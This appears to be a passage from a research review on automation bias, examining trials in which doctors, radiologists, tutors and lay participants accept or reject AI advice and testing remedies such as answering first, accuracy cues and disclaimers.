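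Those averages cover all six vignettes, including the three for which both groups received good advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the adjusted loss on the other three was about 28 points. On the same assumption, doctors who received wrong advice still ranked the correct diagnosis first in about 62% of those cases. This looks much better than the radiologists' results, but consulting the AI was optional. NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, reports that only about 70% of the participants in each group consulted it, so some of the doctors who avoided the errors may never have seen them.

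The 14-point difference doesn't isolate the harm done by wrong advice, because the comparison group received correct advice. Suppose a doctor can't solve a difficult case by herself. With a correct recommendation she gets it right, and with a wrong one she ignores the recommendation and still gets the case wrong. The AI hasn't misled her, but her score is lower than it would have been in the comparison group. Separating the harm of bad advice from the lack of good advice would require a third group without AI. The trial also had no group of untrained doctors, as Sánchez points out, so the course may have helped somewhat, even though it didn't fully protect these doctors from wrong advice.

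The tendency to accept wrong advice may have little to do with AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. This is a reason for caution about human anchors that send people to a colleague, because people may accept a colleague's mistake just as readily.

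Reviewers can also reject too many of the AI's suggestions. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 doctors worked through complex vignettes, half of them with access to GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases. The researchers did not measure why the doctors gained so little. They may have prompted the model badly, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. If dismissal was the main cause, a step that made these doctors more suspicious of the AI would have made their results worse.

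### A chatbot in busy clinics

All of these doctors knew they were taking part in a test with invented or selected cases. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in real care, with 111 specialists and 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China. The researchers randomly assigned patients to see the specialist as usual or to talk first to a chatbot called PreA for about three and a half minutes. Some of the PreA patients had a staff member to help them, which made no noticeable difference. PreA then wrote a report containing the patient's history, suggested tests and up to three possible diagnoses, with evidence for and against each.

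The specialists read this report for an average of 15 seconds before the patient came in. Their consultations then averaged 3.1 minutes with patients who had used PreA alone, compared with 4.4 minutes without it. At the end of their shifts, 72 of the 111 specialists rated PreA useful for their decisions, and 63 of those 72 named its suggested diagnoses among its most valuable features. Doctors who have about three minutes per patient and like the suggested diagnoses seem clearly at risk of automation bias.

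To check whether the specialists were copying PreA's reports, Tao and colleagues took 876 of the specialists' clinical notes, 576 from patients who had used PreA and 300 from patients who hadn't. They used two-thirds of the notes to train a program to tell the two kinds apart and tested it on the rest. Copying should have made the notes differ in a way the program could learn, but it didn't learn any such difference. Its F1 score, which combines how many of the PreA notes it found with how often it was right when it chose one, was 0.57, about what tossing a coin would score with this mix of notes. The researchers also found no significant differences in the numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments in the notes.

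They call this compelling evidence that doctors did not directly adopt the chatbot's content. It is reasonable evidence against copying large amounts of text, which would probably have changed the notes' length or wording, and some evidence that PreA didn't lead doctors to order many more tests. But a doctor can adopt a diagnosis without copying any text. Suppose PreA suggests indigestion for a patient who has heart disease, and the specialist accepts this and writes "indigestion" in her usual shorthand. Her note looks like any other note about indigestion, including those for patients who never used PreA. The program could detect PreA's influence only from a pattern across hundreds of notes, so it would miss an occasional wrong diagnosis.

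The trial also made copying difficult. The researchers had the specialists read the report on the patient's phone to stop them from pasting it into their notes. Because of this added friction, the result doesn't show what doctors would do if the report appeared in the hospital's own software beside an "accept" button. The same specialists also saw patients from every group, so any habit they picked up from PreA's reports could have spread to their other notes and made the groups look more alike.

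In a separate comparison from the same trial, reviewers checked PreA's reports against the specialists' notes for the patients who had used PreA. The diagnoses agreed in 66.7% of cases and disagreed in at most 5.7%. In the rest, the specialist had written nothing to compare. When a note did include a diagnosis, it matched the report more than nine times out of ten. But the specialists recorded no diagnosis before reading the report, so this agreement can't show how often they followed it.

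The researchers also didn't establish which of PreA's diagnoses were wrong, so they couldn't calculate an over-reliance rate. A similar trial could calculate one without planting any errors. Every patient would use the chatbot, but the specialists would see the reports for only half of them, chosen at random. Independent experts would later work out each patient's correct diagnosis. The researchers could then look at the patients the chatbot had misdiagnosed and compare the specialists who had seen its mistake with those who hadn't.

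### Tutors approving an AI's messages

In the PreA trial, a specialist could ignore the report. Some organisations formally require a reviewer to approve the AI's output before it leaves the system. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) describes a trial of this arrangement in five British secondary schools. LearnLM is a Google model adapted for teaching, and Eedi runs a mathematics website where pupils can chat with human tutors.

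The trial included 165 pupils aged 13 to 15. After a wrong answer, 91 of them always received a written hint, while the other 74 were offered a chat with a tutor. In roughly half of these chats, chosen at random, the tutor wrote the messages. In the rest, LearnLM drafted each message, and the tutor approved, edited or replaced it before the pupil saw it. The 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, were told to revise each draft until they would be happy to send it as their own.

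LearnLM produced 3,617 drafts, and the tutors approved 74.4% of them unchanged. The figure rises to 76.4% if it includes drafts in which they changed only one or two characters, often to delete an emoji. The tutors were clearly reading what they approved, because they made 926 changes, most of which had nothing to do with accuracy. The most common reason, in 44.3% of cases, was pacing, because LearnLM kept asking questions of pupils who had already found the answer and wanted to move on. Another 19.5% of changes adjusted the tone.

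| Help after a wrong answer | Correct when retrying the question | Correct on the first question of the next topic |
|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, checked by a tutor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

Pupils with either kind of tutoring were much more likely to correct their mistake than pupils given a hint. The first question on the next topic is a more interesting test, because pupils answered it before receiving any help with it. Those who had just worked with LearnLM did 5.5 percentage points better than those who had worked with a tutor alone, but the uncertainty is large, with a 95% interval from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The test also took place on the same day, and individual pupils switched between the two kinds of tutoring, so it can't show what either would do for them over a school year.

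These results are encouraging for supervised AI tutoring, but they don't show what the supervision added, because no group received LearnLM's drafts unchecked. Pupils might have learned equally well from the unchecked drafts, or the tutors' changes to the pacing might have been essential.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

The LearnLM Team and Eedi describe the model as reliable partly because tutors approved so many of its drafts. But the 76.4% approval rate includes both correct drafts and any drafts whose errors the tutor missed. If 20 of 1,000 drafts contained a mathematical error, a tutor who corrected all 20 and changed another 236 for style would approve 744 unchanged, close to the rate in the trial. A tutor who missed all 20 errors and changed 256 drafts for style would approve the same number.

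The trial's error count doesn't show how many errors the tutors missed, either. The report gives five factual errors in 3,617 drafts, or 0.1%. The tutors found these after the trial by rechecking only the drafts they had edited or rewritten, so the count includes only errors that a tutor had already changed. Any error that a tutor had approved would be among the 2,691 drafts they did not recheck.

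One of the five also shows that a small edit can correct a real mistake. In a question to a pupil, LearnLM had given the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2, and the tutor changed it to 3. Because she altered only one character, the draft counts among the 76.4% that tutors approved with "zero or minimal edits".

The true number of missed errors was probably low. The software gave LearnLM the question, the correct answer and an explanation of the pupil's likely misunderstanding, so it was unlikely to make many mistakes. Checking a one-line message about school mathematics is also easy for a mathematics teacher, and far easier than checking a mammogram. But in a larger deployment, a school might have each tutor help several pupils at once, which 82.4% of the tutors surveyed chose as LearnLM's most useful feature. Each tutor would then have less time per message, which tends to increase automation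 bias.

The researchers could find out inexpensively by having someone who didn't take part recheck a random sample of the approved drafts. If that person read 300 and found no errors, the true error rate among approved drafts would very probably be below 1%, or fewer than 27 of the 2,691. To learn how well the tutors detect errors, the researchers would have to plant some and use software to stop any that a tutor approved from reaching a pupil.

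Reviewers who check individual outputs carefully can still miss that a system performs badly overall. Sánchez gives the example of a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. Researchers who examined 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors and nurses had been responding to the alerts one patient at a time, so they couldn't see these overall rates.

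### What European law requires of reviewers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is unusual in mentioning automation bias by name. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes most medical AI, as well as systems that sort job applications or mark students' work. A general chat assistant that helps an employee draft a report is normally not in this category. The article requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much, particularly when the system makes a recommendation and a person decides.

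The law, then, requires awareness of automation bias. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch, and for most systems it doesn't prescribe a step such as recording one's own answer first. The exception is systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, where at least two competent people must generally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. The provider of a hospital's AI system could plausibly meet the awareness requirement with a warning in the manual and a training course. But the doctors in Pakistan had completed 20 hours of training that included critical evaluation of an LLM's output, and wrong recommendations still appear to have misled some of them.

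Hospitals and schools also have longer to prepare than the original Act gave them, because an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to Sánchez, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in recruitment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, which covers most medical devices. The previous dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027.

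## Does giving your own answer first reduce deference to wrong advice?

Giving your own answer first usually reduces deference to wrong advice, but it often makes people less willing to accept right advice too, and it rarely improves their overall accuracy. The best-known experiment pooled this design with two other forcing designs, so it provides only indirect evidence about answering first.

### Choosing ingredients with an unreliable AI

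That experiment is the founding study of cognitive forcing with AI advice. Buçinca and colleagues gave 199 online workers a task that needs no professional training. Each question showed a photograph of a meal, and participants had to swap its highest-carbohydrate ingredient for a low-carbohydrate one with a similar flavour. They chose each ingredient from a list of about ten, so random guessing would get both right about 1% of the time.

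A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised in the photograph and suggested four replacements for the one with the most carbohydrates, with figures for how much carbohydrate each would save and how similar its flavour was. In a quarter of the questions, the researchers made the AI miss the main source of carbohydrates, so it suggested replacing an ingredient that contained little carbohydrate.

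In one design, participants worked without the AI. Two others showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of these added a confidence percentage when the AI was unsure. The remaining three were forcing designs. In "on demand", participants saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button. In "update", they answered first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer. In "wait", they saw a message for 30 seconds claiming that the AI was processing the image, and then saw the suggestion. Each person used two designs and answered 12 scored questions with each.

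| | No AI | Immediate explanation (two designs) | Forcing (three designs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Removed the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Removed the ingredient the AI wrongly chose | – | 64% | 48% |
| Both choices right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Both choices right, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

On questions the AI got wrong, people without the AI removed the right ingredient about half the time, while people who saw its suggestion immediately did so only 8% of the time. The forcing designs recovered just under half of this lost accuracy. They also cut over-reliance on the AI's choice of ingredient from 64% to 48%. When the researchers counted only people who had copied both of the AI's choices, over-reliance fell from 30% to 26%, a drop that could be due to chance.

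Overall accuracy stayed the same. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the averages imply that when it was right, people with immediate explanations removed the correct ingredient about 72% of the time, compared with about 67% for people with forcing designs. This small loss nearly cancelled the large gain on questions where the AI was wrong, because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong.

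Buçinca and colleagues report these results only for the three forcing designs combined, so we can't tell how well own-answer-first worked by itself. They found no significant differences between the individual designs, but participants gave only about 130 answers to wrong advice under each one, so the researchers could have missed a noticeable difference.

### Who gained, and who disliked it

The researchers also worried that forcing designs might mainly help people who already enjoy thinking hard. They measured this trait, called need for cognition, with four questions and split participants at the median score. Overall, high scorers made both choices correctly in 44% of questions, compared with 23% for low scorers.

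Forcing also helped high scorers more. When the AI was wrong, high scorers got both choices right 11% of the time with forcing, compared with 2% without it. Low scorers improved from 3% to 6%, a rise that could be due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing designs could widen the gap between the two groups.

The gap is less clear for the easier half of the task. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the rate of removing the right ingredient from 8% to 29% among high scorers and from 9% to 26% among low scorers, so both groups gained substantially. The researchers tested the effect of forcing in each group separately, which is weaker evidence of unequal benefit than testing whether the two gains differed.

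Later work has not settled how much this trait matters. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* treats it as a promising basis for adapting an AI's help to the individual, partly because earlier research found that high scorers gain more from explanations given without a recommendation. But Cau (2025) found no significant difference in accuracy between high and low scorers who judged loan applications with an AI's help.

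People may like the most effective designs least. Participants rated forcing designs as more complex than immediate explanations (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5). On average, they also trusted the system slightly less with forcing and were slightly less willing to use it often, but those differences could be due to chance. The stronger evidence is a correlation in which participants who trusted and liked a system less tended to do better when its advice was wrong.

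Buçinca and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between effectiveness and acceptability. Noticing the AI's mistakes could also lower people's ratings, since someone who sees that it has missed the rice on the plate has good reason to trust it less. But that wouldn't fully explain the ratings from people high in need for cognition. They gained most from forcing, yet they became less willing to use the system often (their rating fell from 3.75 to 3.44), while ratings from people low in need for cognition did not fall. A company that chose a design based on user satisfaction might therefore drop forcing because of complaints from the people it helps most.

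### Radiologists who rarely changed their minds

The experiment by Fogliato and colleagues with veterinary radiologists better isolates the effect of answering first, because the only planned difference between the groups was when they saw the AI's findings. Eleven radiologists saw them with the X-ray, and eight saw them after recording their own findings. Both groups had a median of nine years' experience.

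Answering first modestly reduced agreement with the AI. When the AI flagged a finding as present, radiologists who saw the flag from the start reported that finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered first. A better test of the flag's effect compares findings with AI confidence scores just below and just above 60%. The scores were almost the same, but a red flag appeared only when the score reached 60%.

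| AI's confidence that the finding was present | Reported by radiologists who saw the AI immediately | Reported by radiologists who answered first |
|---|---|---|
| 55–59% (no flag) | 20% | 25% |
| 60–65% (flag) | 48% | 40% |

Reports rose by 15 points among radiologists who answered before seeing the flag and by 28 points among those who saw it immediately. The 15-point rise probably reflects the X-rays more than the flag, since those radiologists had already formed an opinion when they saw it. The 13-point difference is a rough estimate of how much the flag itself influenced the group that saw it immediately.

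Most of this influence was on findings that did not need immediate care. Radiologists reported 76% of the flagged ones when they saw the AI's output immediately and 65% when they answered first. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists put more effort into critical findings whatever the AI showed them. If so, answering first would make the least difference in the cases where a hospital would most want protection. However, the researchers decided to make this comparison only after seeing their results.

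The radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 judgements after seeing the AI's advice, and followed the AI in only about 5% of the cases where they had disagreed with it. Confirmation bias and a dislike of wasting the effort already put into a decision may explain part of this reluctance. Fogliato and colleagues also cite research in which people regretted reversing a decision more than sticking with it, even though reversals led to better outcomes.

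Recording their own answer first did not noticeably slow radiologists down, although delay is a common objection to this step. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray, but reading times varied so much between individuals that a small delay would have been hard to detect.

### When the AI is the better diagnostician

A reluctance to change one's mind is costly if the AI is usually right. Suppose that a doctor adopts the AI's answer in a share r of cases and otherwise uses her own, without being able to tell which is better. Her accuracy is then an average of the two:

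accuracy = r × (AI's accuracy) + (1 − r) × (her own accuracy)

If she is right in 75% of cases and the AI in 87%, following the AI less often lowers her accuracy, by 1.2 percentage points for each ten-point fall in r. If she were more accurate than the AI, following it less often would help her.

She can do better than this average by being selective about when she switches, but that is difficult. Take 100 cases with two possible diagnoses each, and suppose that the doctor is right in 80, the AI is right in 90, and their mistakes are unrelated. They would disagree in about 26 cases, with the AI right in 18 and the doctor in eight. To beat the AI's 90 without giving up any of her eight right answers, she has to accept at least 11 of the 18 corrections. Someone who followed the AI in only 5% of disagreements, as the veterinary radiologists did, would switch in about one of the 26 cases.

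In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) compared the two orders in a randomised trial with 70 American doctors. The doctors had an hour to work through up to six difficult vignettes with a version of GPT-4 customised for the task. For each case, they gave three possible diagnoses with evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps. Doctors in the AI-first group could use the chatbot from the start. Doctors in the AI-second group first answered using conventional resources such as Google and medical databases, then pasted their answers into the chatbot. The chatbot gave its own analysis and summarised where it agreed and disagreed with the doctors, who could then revise their answers.

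| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional resources | 75% |
| Doctors who answered first, then saw the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both groups scored clearly higher than doctors with conventional resources. The group that saw the AI first scored three points higher than the other, but this difference could be due to chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.7 points worse to 7.6 points better). The AI's own score, 90% according to the paper's abstract, did not differ significantly from that of the doctors who used it.

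The order mattered more for the final diagnosis and next steps, which Everett and colleagues call clinically actionable decisions. On these, the AI-first doctors scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered first (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). The groups scored almost the same on the evidence for and against each diagnosis. This is roughly what one would expect if answering first made doctors a little slower to accept good advice about what to do. But the interval is wide and this was one of several secondary comparisons, so another trial would need to confirm the result.

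After answering first, these doctors were still more willing to change their answers than the radiologists were. Once they saw the AI's analysis, their scores on the actionable decisions rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12. The difference may be partly due to the task, since a doctor who has listed three diagnoses can add the AI's best idea without rejecting her own, while a radiologist who has marked a finding as absent has to reverse herself. The chatbot also commented on each doctor's reasoning, whereas the radiologists saw only a percentage and a flag.

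The trial can't show whether answering first protected doctors from wrong advice, because the researchers planted no errors and didn't report scores separately for cases the AI got wrong. Order also wasn't the only difference between the two groups. Everyone who answered first received the summary of agreements and disagreements, but it was optional for the others. The score for conventional resources came from the AI-second group's first answers, so part of that group's seven-point improvement could have come from looking at each case again.

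The researchers had instructed the chatbot to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answer, but the transcripts suggested that it did not always do so. A doctor who answers first to avoid anchoring on the AI may therefore cause the AI to anchor on her answer, a problem that does not arise with an X-ray classifier. If the AI then repeats her mistake, she will think a second opinion has confirmed it. Software could prevent this by having the AI complete its analysis before it receives her answer.

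Having doctors give their own answer before seeing the AI's is a poor choice for a hospital if the AI is clearly better than they are and they can't tell when it is wrong. The loss of accuracy may be acceptable if the aim is to keep people using their own skills, as in tutoring that has students attempt a problem first.

### Advice on request, or only after a disagreement

In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with a more accurate AI. Members of the public in Germany saw two photographs of faces and decided whether they showed the same man. The AI's advice came from a real face recognition model that was right for 92.5% of the pairs, so participants saw little wrong advice.

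In the first experiment, 80 participants saw the AI's verdict automatically for half the pairs and had to press a key for it for the other half. They asked for it only 26.5% of the time. When they asked, they tended to follow it, probably because they asked when they were unsure. When they didn't ask, they did better on pairs the AI got wrong and worse on pairs it got right. Showing the verdict only on request therefore reduced reliance on both right and wrong advice, and these effects cancelled out, so overall accuracy was about the same as with automatic advice.

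In the second experiment, 77 participants always saw the verdict, and a score for the similarity of the two faces appeared either automatically or on request. Participants requested the score for about one pair in eight, apparently when they already doubted the verdict, and then followed the verdict less. This made them less accurate when the verdict was right. They were somewhat more accurate when it was wrong, but that could be chance.

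Only the third experiment asked participants to answer before seeing the AI's verdict. Its 86 participants judged some pairs without advice and some with the verdict shown immediately. For the rest, they answered first and saw the verdict only if it contradicted their answer. When it did, they could change their answer, and they did so 44% of the time.

| Share of all decisions | Advice shown immediately | Own answer first, advice only after a disagreement |
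|---|---|---|
| AI right, final answer wrong | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| AI wrong, final answer wrong | 2.1% | 2.8% |
| Final answer right | 92.3% | 93.2% |

Kokje and colleagues conclude that delayed or selective advice can reduce over-reliance while increasing under-reliance. The first experiment broadly supports this. Whether the third does depends on which decisions one counts. When participants saw advice, those who had answered first rejected right advice far more often. But they saw advice only when their own answer differed from it, while the other condition included all the easy pairs on which nearly everyone agreed with the AI.

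When every decision is counted, the result is nearly the opposite, as the table shows. With own-answer-first, people made fewer mistakes when the AI was right and more when it was wrong. Each method produced 258 decisions on pairs that the AI got wrong. With own-answer-first, 97 of those final answers were wrong, compared with 73 when the advice appeared immediately. The advice did not cause most of those 97 mistakes. In 66 of them, the participant had made the same mistake as the AI before seeing the advice, so no disagreement prompted a second look. In the other 31, the participant started with the right answer and switched to the AI's wrong one.

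These 258 decisions concerned only nine pairs of faces, so a different nine could have changed the result. But software that alerts people only when they disagree with the AI can't help when both make the same mistake, as in the 66 shared errors. Such software saves time, and here people and AI together were more accurate than the AI alone, though by less than one percentage point.

### Biased advice in psychiatric emergencies

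Vejandla and colleagues (2026) tested three forcing functions with 373 people making decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies. According to *AI Watchdog*, which cites the experiment, none of the three reduced the bias that the AI's recommendations introduced, and the failure was most marked among people low in need for cognition. That last result fits the pattern Buçinca and colleagues found.

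An earlier experiment on a similar decision suggests that people's own judgement was worth protecting. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. Without an AI, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same AI flagged features of the situation without making a recommendation, their decisions stayed unbiased.

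Forcing might fail here partly because this kind of error is hard to see in a single case. A recommendation to send the police to a particular man may look reasonable, and thinking about it longer won't reveal that the AI would have recommended an ambulance for someone else in the same condition. Changing what the AI displays doesn't depend on the user noticing the error.

### Better judgement, or only less reliance?

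Supporters of giving your own answer first claim that it protects people's judgement, so they can tell good advice from bad. The rival claim is that it only makes people follow all advice less. Over-reliance would fall in either case, so it is more informative to measure how much answering first worsens people's performance when the advice is right.

The meal experiment's results, with its three forcing designs combined, suggest that forcing made people more selective about when to follow the AI. On questions the AI got wrong, forcing raised accuracy from 8% to 27%, while people without the AI removed the right ingredient 49% of the time. If forcing had only made people use their own answers more often, they would have had to do so on an extra 39% of these questions to improve that much. Doing the same when the AI was right would have lowered accuracy by about 23 points, because unaided people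 were right on only about 40% of those questions. The actual drop was about five points. These figures are rough because they come from rounded averages, but the gap is wide enough to support this interpretation.

However, the AI's mistakes in that experiment were unusually easy to catch. It listed the ingredients it had recognised, so anyone who compared the list with the photograph could see that the bread or rice was missing. A doctor who checks an AI's diagnosis closely often has no such obvious sign of a mistake.

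People who answered first in the face-matching experiment were selective too. When the AI contradicted them, they switched to its answer 59% of the time if it was right and 16% of the time if it was wrong, so the rival claim can't be the whole explanation. But people who saw the AI's verdict immediately must also have been selective, because their overall accuracy was about the same. Answering first may therefore have done little to make people more selective.

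The experiment with veterinary radiologists is the most relevant test, because the participants were professionals and the groups differed in the order of the steps. On findings where experts usually agree, those who answered first were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for those who saw its advice immediately. When the AI was right, the figures were 94% and 96%. Answering first would therefore lower overall accuracy, despite gaining four points on wrong advice and losing only two on right advice, because the AI was right much more often than it was wrong. With only 19 participants, though, the four-point gain could easily be chance, so the experiment can't show whether answering first made the radiologists better judges of the AI's advice or only less interested in it.

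## Do accuracy cues, warnings and prompts to ask a person help?

An accuracy cue can help if it distinguishes right advice from wrong, and a cue designed to do this improved doctors' scores in a randomised trial. Warnings that are the same for every answer have had weaker and less consistent effects. Users can ignore cues, warnings and prompts to ask a person, whereas own-answer-first steps require them to give their own answer first.

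### A traffic light for doctors

After finding that an LLM's errors misled AI-trained doctors, the team in Pakistan tested an on-screen nudge as a remedy (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026, preprint, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*). They randomly assigned 72 AI-trained doctors to diagnose six vignettes with or without the nudge. Both groups could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the six recommendations.

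The nudge combined a statement of ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks, which was the same for every case, with a numerical rating and a coloured light for each recommendation. The rating and the light were both based on the average of ratings from three LLMs. According to the trial's registration, as reproduced on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was at least that high but under 100%, and green at 100%.

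Suppose, with invented figures, that ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy is 85%. If the three models rate a recommendation at 95%, 90% and 40%, the average is 75% and the light is red. If they rate it at 95%, 95% and 70%, the average is about 87% and the light is orange, even though one model's rating is well below the benchmark.

The benchmark figure, which Qazi and colleagues call an "anchoring cue", gives doctors a starting estimate of how reliable the AI is. It is not a human anchor, because it doesn't require doctors to record their own diagnosis or ask a colleague.

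Doctors who received the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on average than those who saw the recommendations alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The reviewers who scored the answers didn't know which group each doctor was in. In the team's first trial, recommendations with three planted errors lowered scores by 14 points compared with error-free ones, so the nudge may have recovered about half of such a loss. That comparison is rough because the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT and may have differed in other ways.

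The final diagnosis counted for a large part of the score. Syfrah (2026), a website that also reproduces the registration, lists 18 points for the most accurate final diagnosis and nine for a reasonable one. Each plausible alternative, correct finding or correct next step earned at most one point. A doctor who replaced ChatGPT's wrong diagnosis with the right one would gain far more than one who kept the same diagnosis and explained it better.

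### Better thinking or better information

Qazi and colleagues present the nudge as a way to "preserve clinical judgment", which their result doesn't establish because the nudge also gave doctors information that the control group lacked. If the light is usually red when ChatGPT is wrong, a doctor can raise her score by distrusting every recommendation with a red light, without examining the patient's test results any more closely. She may only be deferring less to ChatGPT and more to the models that rated it.

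Including some cases with a misleading light would help separate these explanations. If a wrong recommendation gets a green light and nudged doctors still catch the error more often than the control group, the nudge has probably made them check more carefully. If they catch it less often, they are relying on the light. The registration includes a plan to compare the nudge's effect across colours, which could provide part of the answer.

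The trial also didn't test the two parts of the nudge separately. The benchmark figure can change how often doctors follow ChatGPT overall, but it can't help them pick out the wrong recommendations. It may even have been unhelpful here, because ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy is presumably well above 50%, the share of recommendations that were right in the trial. The light therefore seems more likely to have produced the gain. Confirming this would take four groups, shown only the benchmark figure, only the rating and light, both, or neither.

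The abstract doesn't show whether the nudge made doctors reject good advice. It gives only one difference for all six cases, and that 7.6-point average could come from very different results on the three cases with correct recommendations. The table shows some possibilities and what each would mean with an AI that was wrong in 10% of cases.

| Change in score when the AI was right | Change needed when it was wrong | Overall change if the AI is wrong in 10% of cases |
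|---|---|---|
| +3 points | +12.2 points | +3.9 points |
| 0 | +15.2 points | +1.5 points |
| −3 points | +18.2 points | −0.9 points |
| −5 points | +20.2 points | −2.5 points |

A loss of three points on correct recommendations would be enough to make the nudge harmful with the more accurate AI. Such a loss is plausible, since a doctor who saw a red or orange light beside a correct recommendation could decide to reject it. But the light could also have made doctors more confident in good advice, and then the nudge would help whether the AI was right or wrong.

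### How the light would perform in a hospital

The value of a red light depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose the light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. If half of all recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, about 89% of red lights mark a real error. If 5% are wrong, only about 30% of red lights from the same system do, and doctors would soon learn that most are false alarms.

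The light may also detect planted errors more easily than natural ones. According to the registration, the three rating models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro Thinking and GPT-5.1, so GPT-5.1 both wrote the recommendations and rated them. It may flag an error that researchers insert into ChatGPT's text, because it would have answered differently, but it will probably rate its own wrong answers highly. Models from other companies may share some of its mistakes because they are trained on similar text. A trial using errors that ChatGPT made by itself would show how much of the benefit remains.

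If the light does detect natural errors well, a hospital could use the ratings in other ways. Software could withhold recommendations with low ratings, or rerun the models on the case. These options would take less of the doctor's attention than a coloured light, so a future trial should compare them with the light.

### A disclaimer, highlighted words and a hidden answer

In their two-stage experiment, Bo and colleagues tested simpler cues and the effect of having the AI argue for an answer without stating it. They randomly assigned 400 online workers to one of four versions of GPT-4o's advice. The workers answered two difficult logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, and estimated the number of beans in two jars.

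The control version recommended an answer and gave a short explanation. The disclaimer version added a sentence reminding participants to verify the information because the model might not have their full context. The highlighting version used pink or red for words that the model had generated with low confidence. The fourth version, "implicit answer", gave an argument for one LSAT option without naming it. For the beans, it gave every step of a calculation except the last.

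Bo and colleagues used slightly different definitions from Schemmer's team. They excluded cases where the participant already agreed with the AI, and called advice helpful if following it would have improved the answer. They then divided the rate at which people followed helpful advice by the rate for unhelpful advice. A ratio of 1 means people followed both equally often, and a higher ratio means they were more selective. For the beans, the table counts people as following the advice if they moved more than halfway towards it.

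| | Control | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Implicit answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT: followed helpful advice | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| LSAT: followed unhelpful advice | 56% | 44% | 38% | 37% |
| LSAT: ratio | 1.17 | 1.62 | 1.35 | 1.54 |
| Beans: followed helpful advice | 80% | 74% | 80% | 45% |
| Beans: followed unhelpful advice | 61% | 53% | 58% | 45% |
| Beans: ratio | 1.32 | 1.38 | 1.37 | 1.01 |

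On the LSAT questions, highlighting and implicit answers clearly reduced over-reliance. People in those groups also followed helpful advice less often, although that drop could be due to chance. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio on these questions, and no version significantly improved it on the bean questions. Implicit answers also reduced over-reliance on the bean questions, but people who saw them followed helpful and unhelpful advice equally often. Bo and colleagues suggest that some people ignored the advice because finishing the calculation did not seem worth the effort.

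The ratio can rise simply because people follow less advice. Someone who follows 90% of helpful advice and 60% of unhelpful advice has a ratio of 1.5. Someone who follows 20% and 10% has a ratio of 2, although she ignores most of the helpful advice. The disclaimer's result on the LSAT doesn't have this problem, since people who saw the disclaimer followed slightly more helpful advice than the control group did.

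### How much the disclaimer achieved

The disclaimer's success is still weak evidence that disclaimers work. If the disclaimer had no effect, a result as strong as the improvement in the LSAT ratio would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The researchers compared the three interventions with the control on 36 results, and about two of those would look significant by chance alone. Eight were significant, so the interventions probably had some real effects, but the disclaimer's LSAT result was the weakest of the eight. It came from just two questions, and the separate changes behind it, a rise in following helpful advice and a fall in following unhelpful advice, were not significant by themselves.

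None of the interventions made people's final answers significantly more accurate. Across all groups, participants got 36.0% of the LSAT questions right alone and 46.1% with advice. They would have got 62.1% right if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the AI's. On the bean questions, the average error was 45.7% before the advice and 47.0% after.

Over-reliance could fall without accuracy rising partly because of how the researchers defined over-reliance. Suppose the right answer to an LSAT question is D, the participant first chooses B and the AI recommends C. Switching to C counts as over-reliance and staying with B counts as correct self-reliance, although both answers are wrong. Such cases were probably common, since most first answers to the LSAT questions were wrong.

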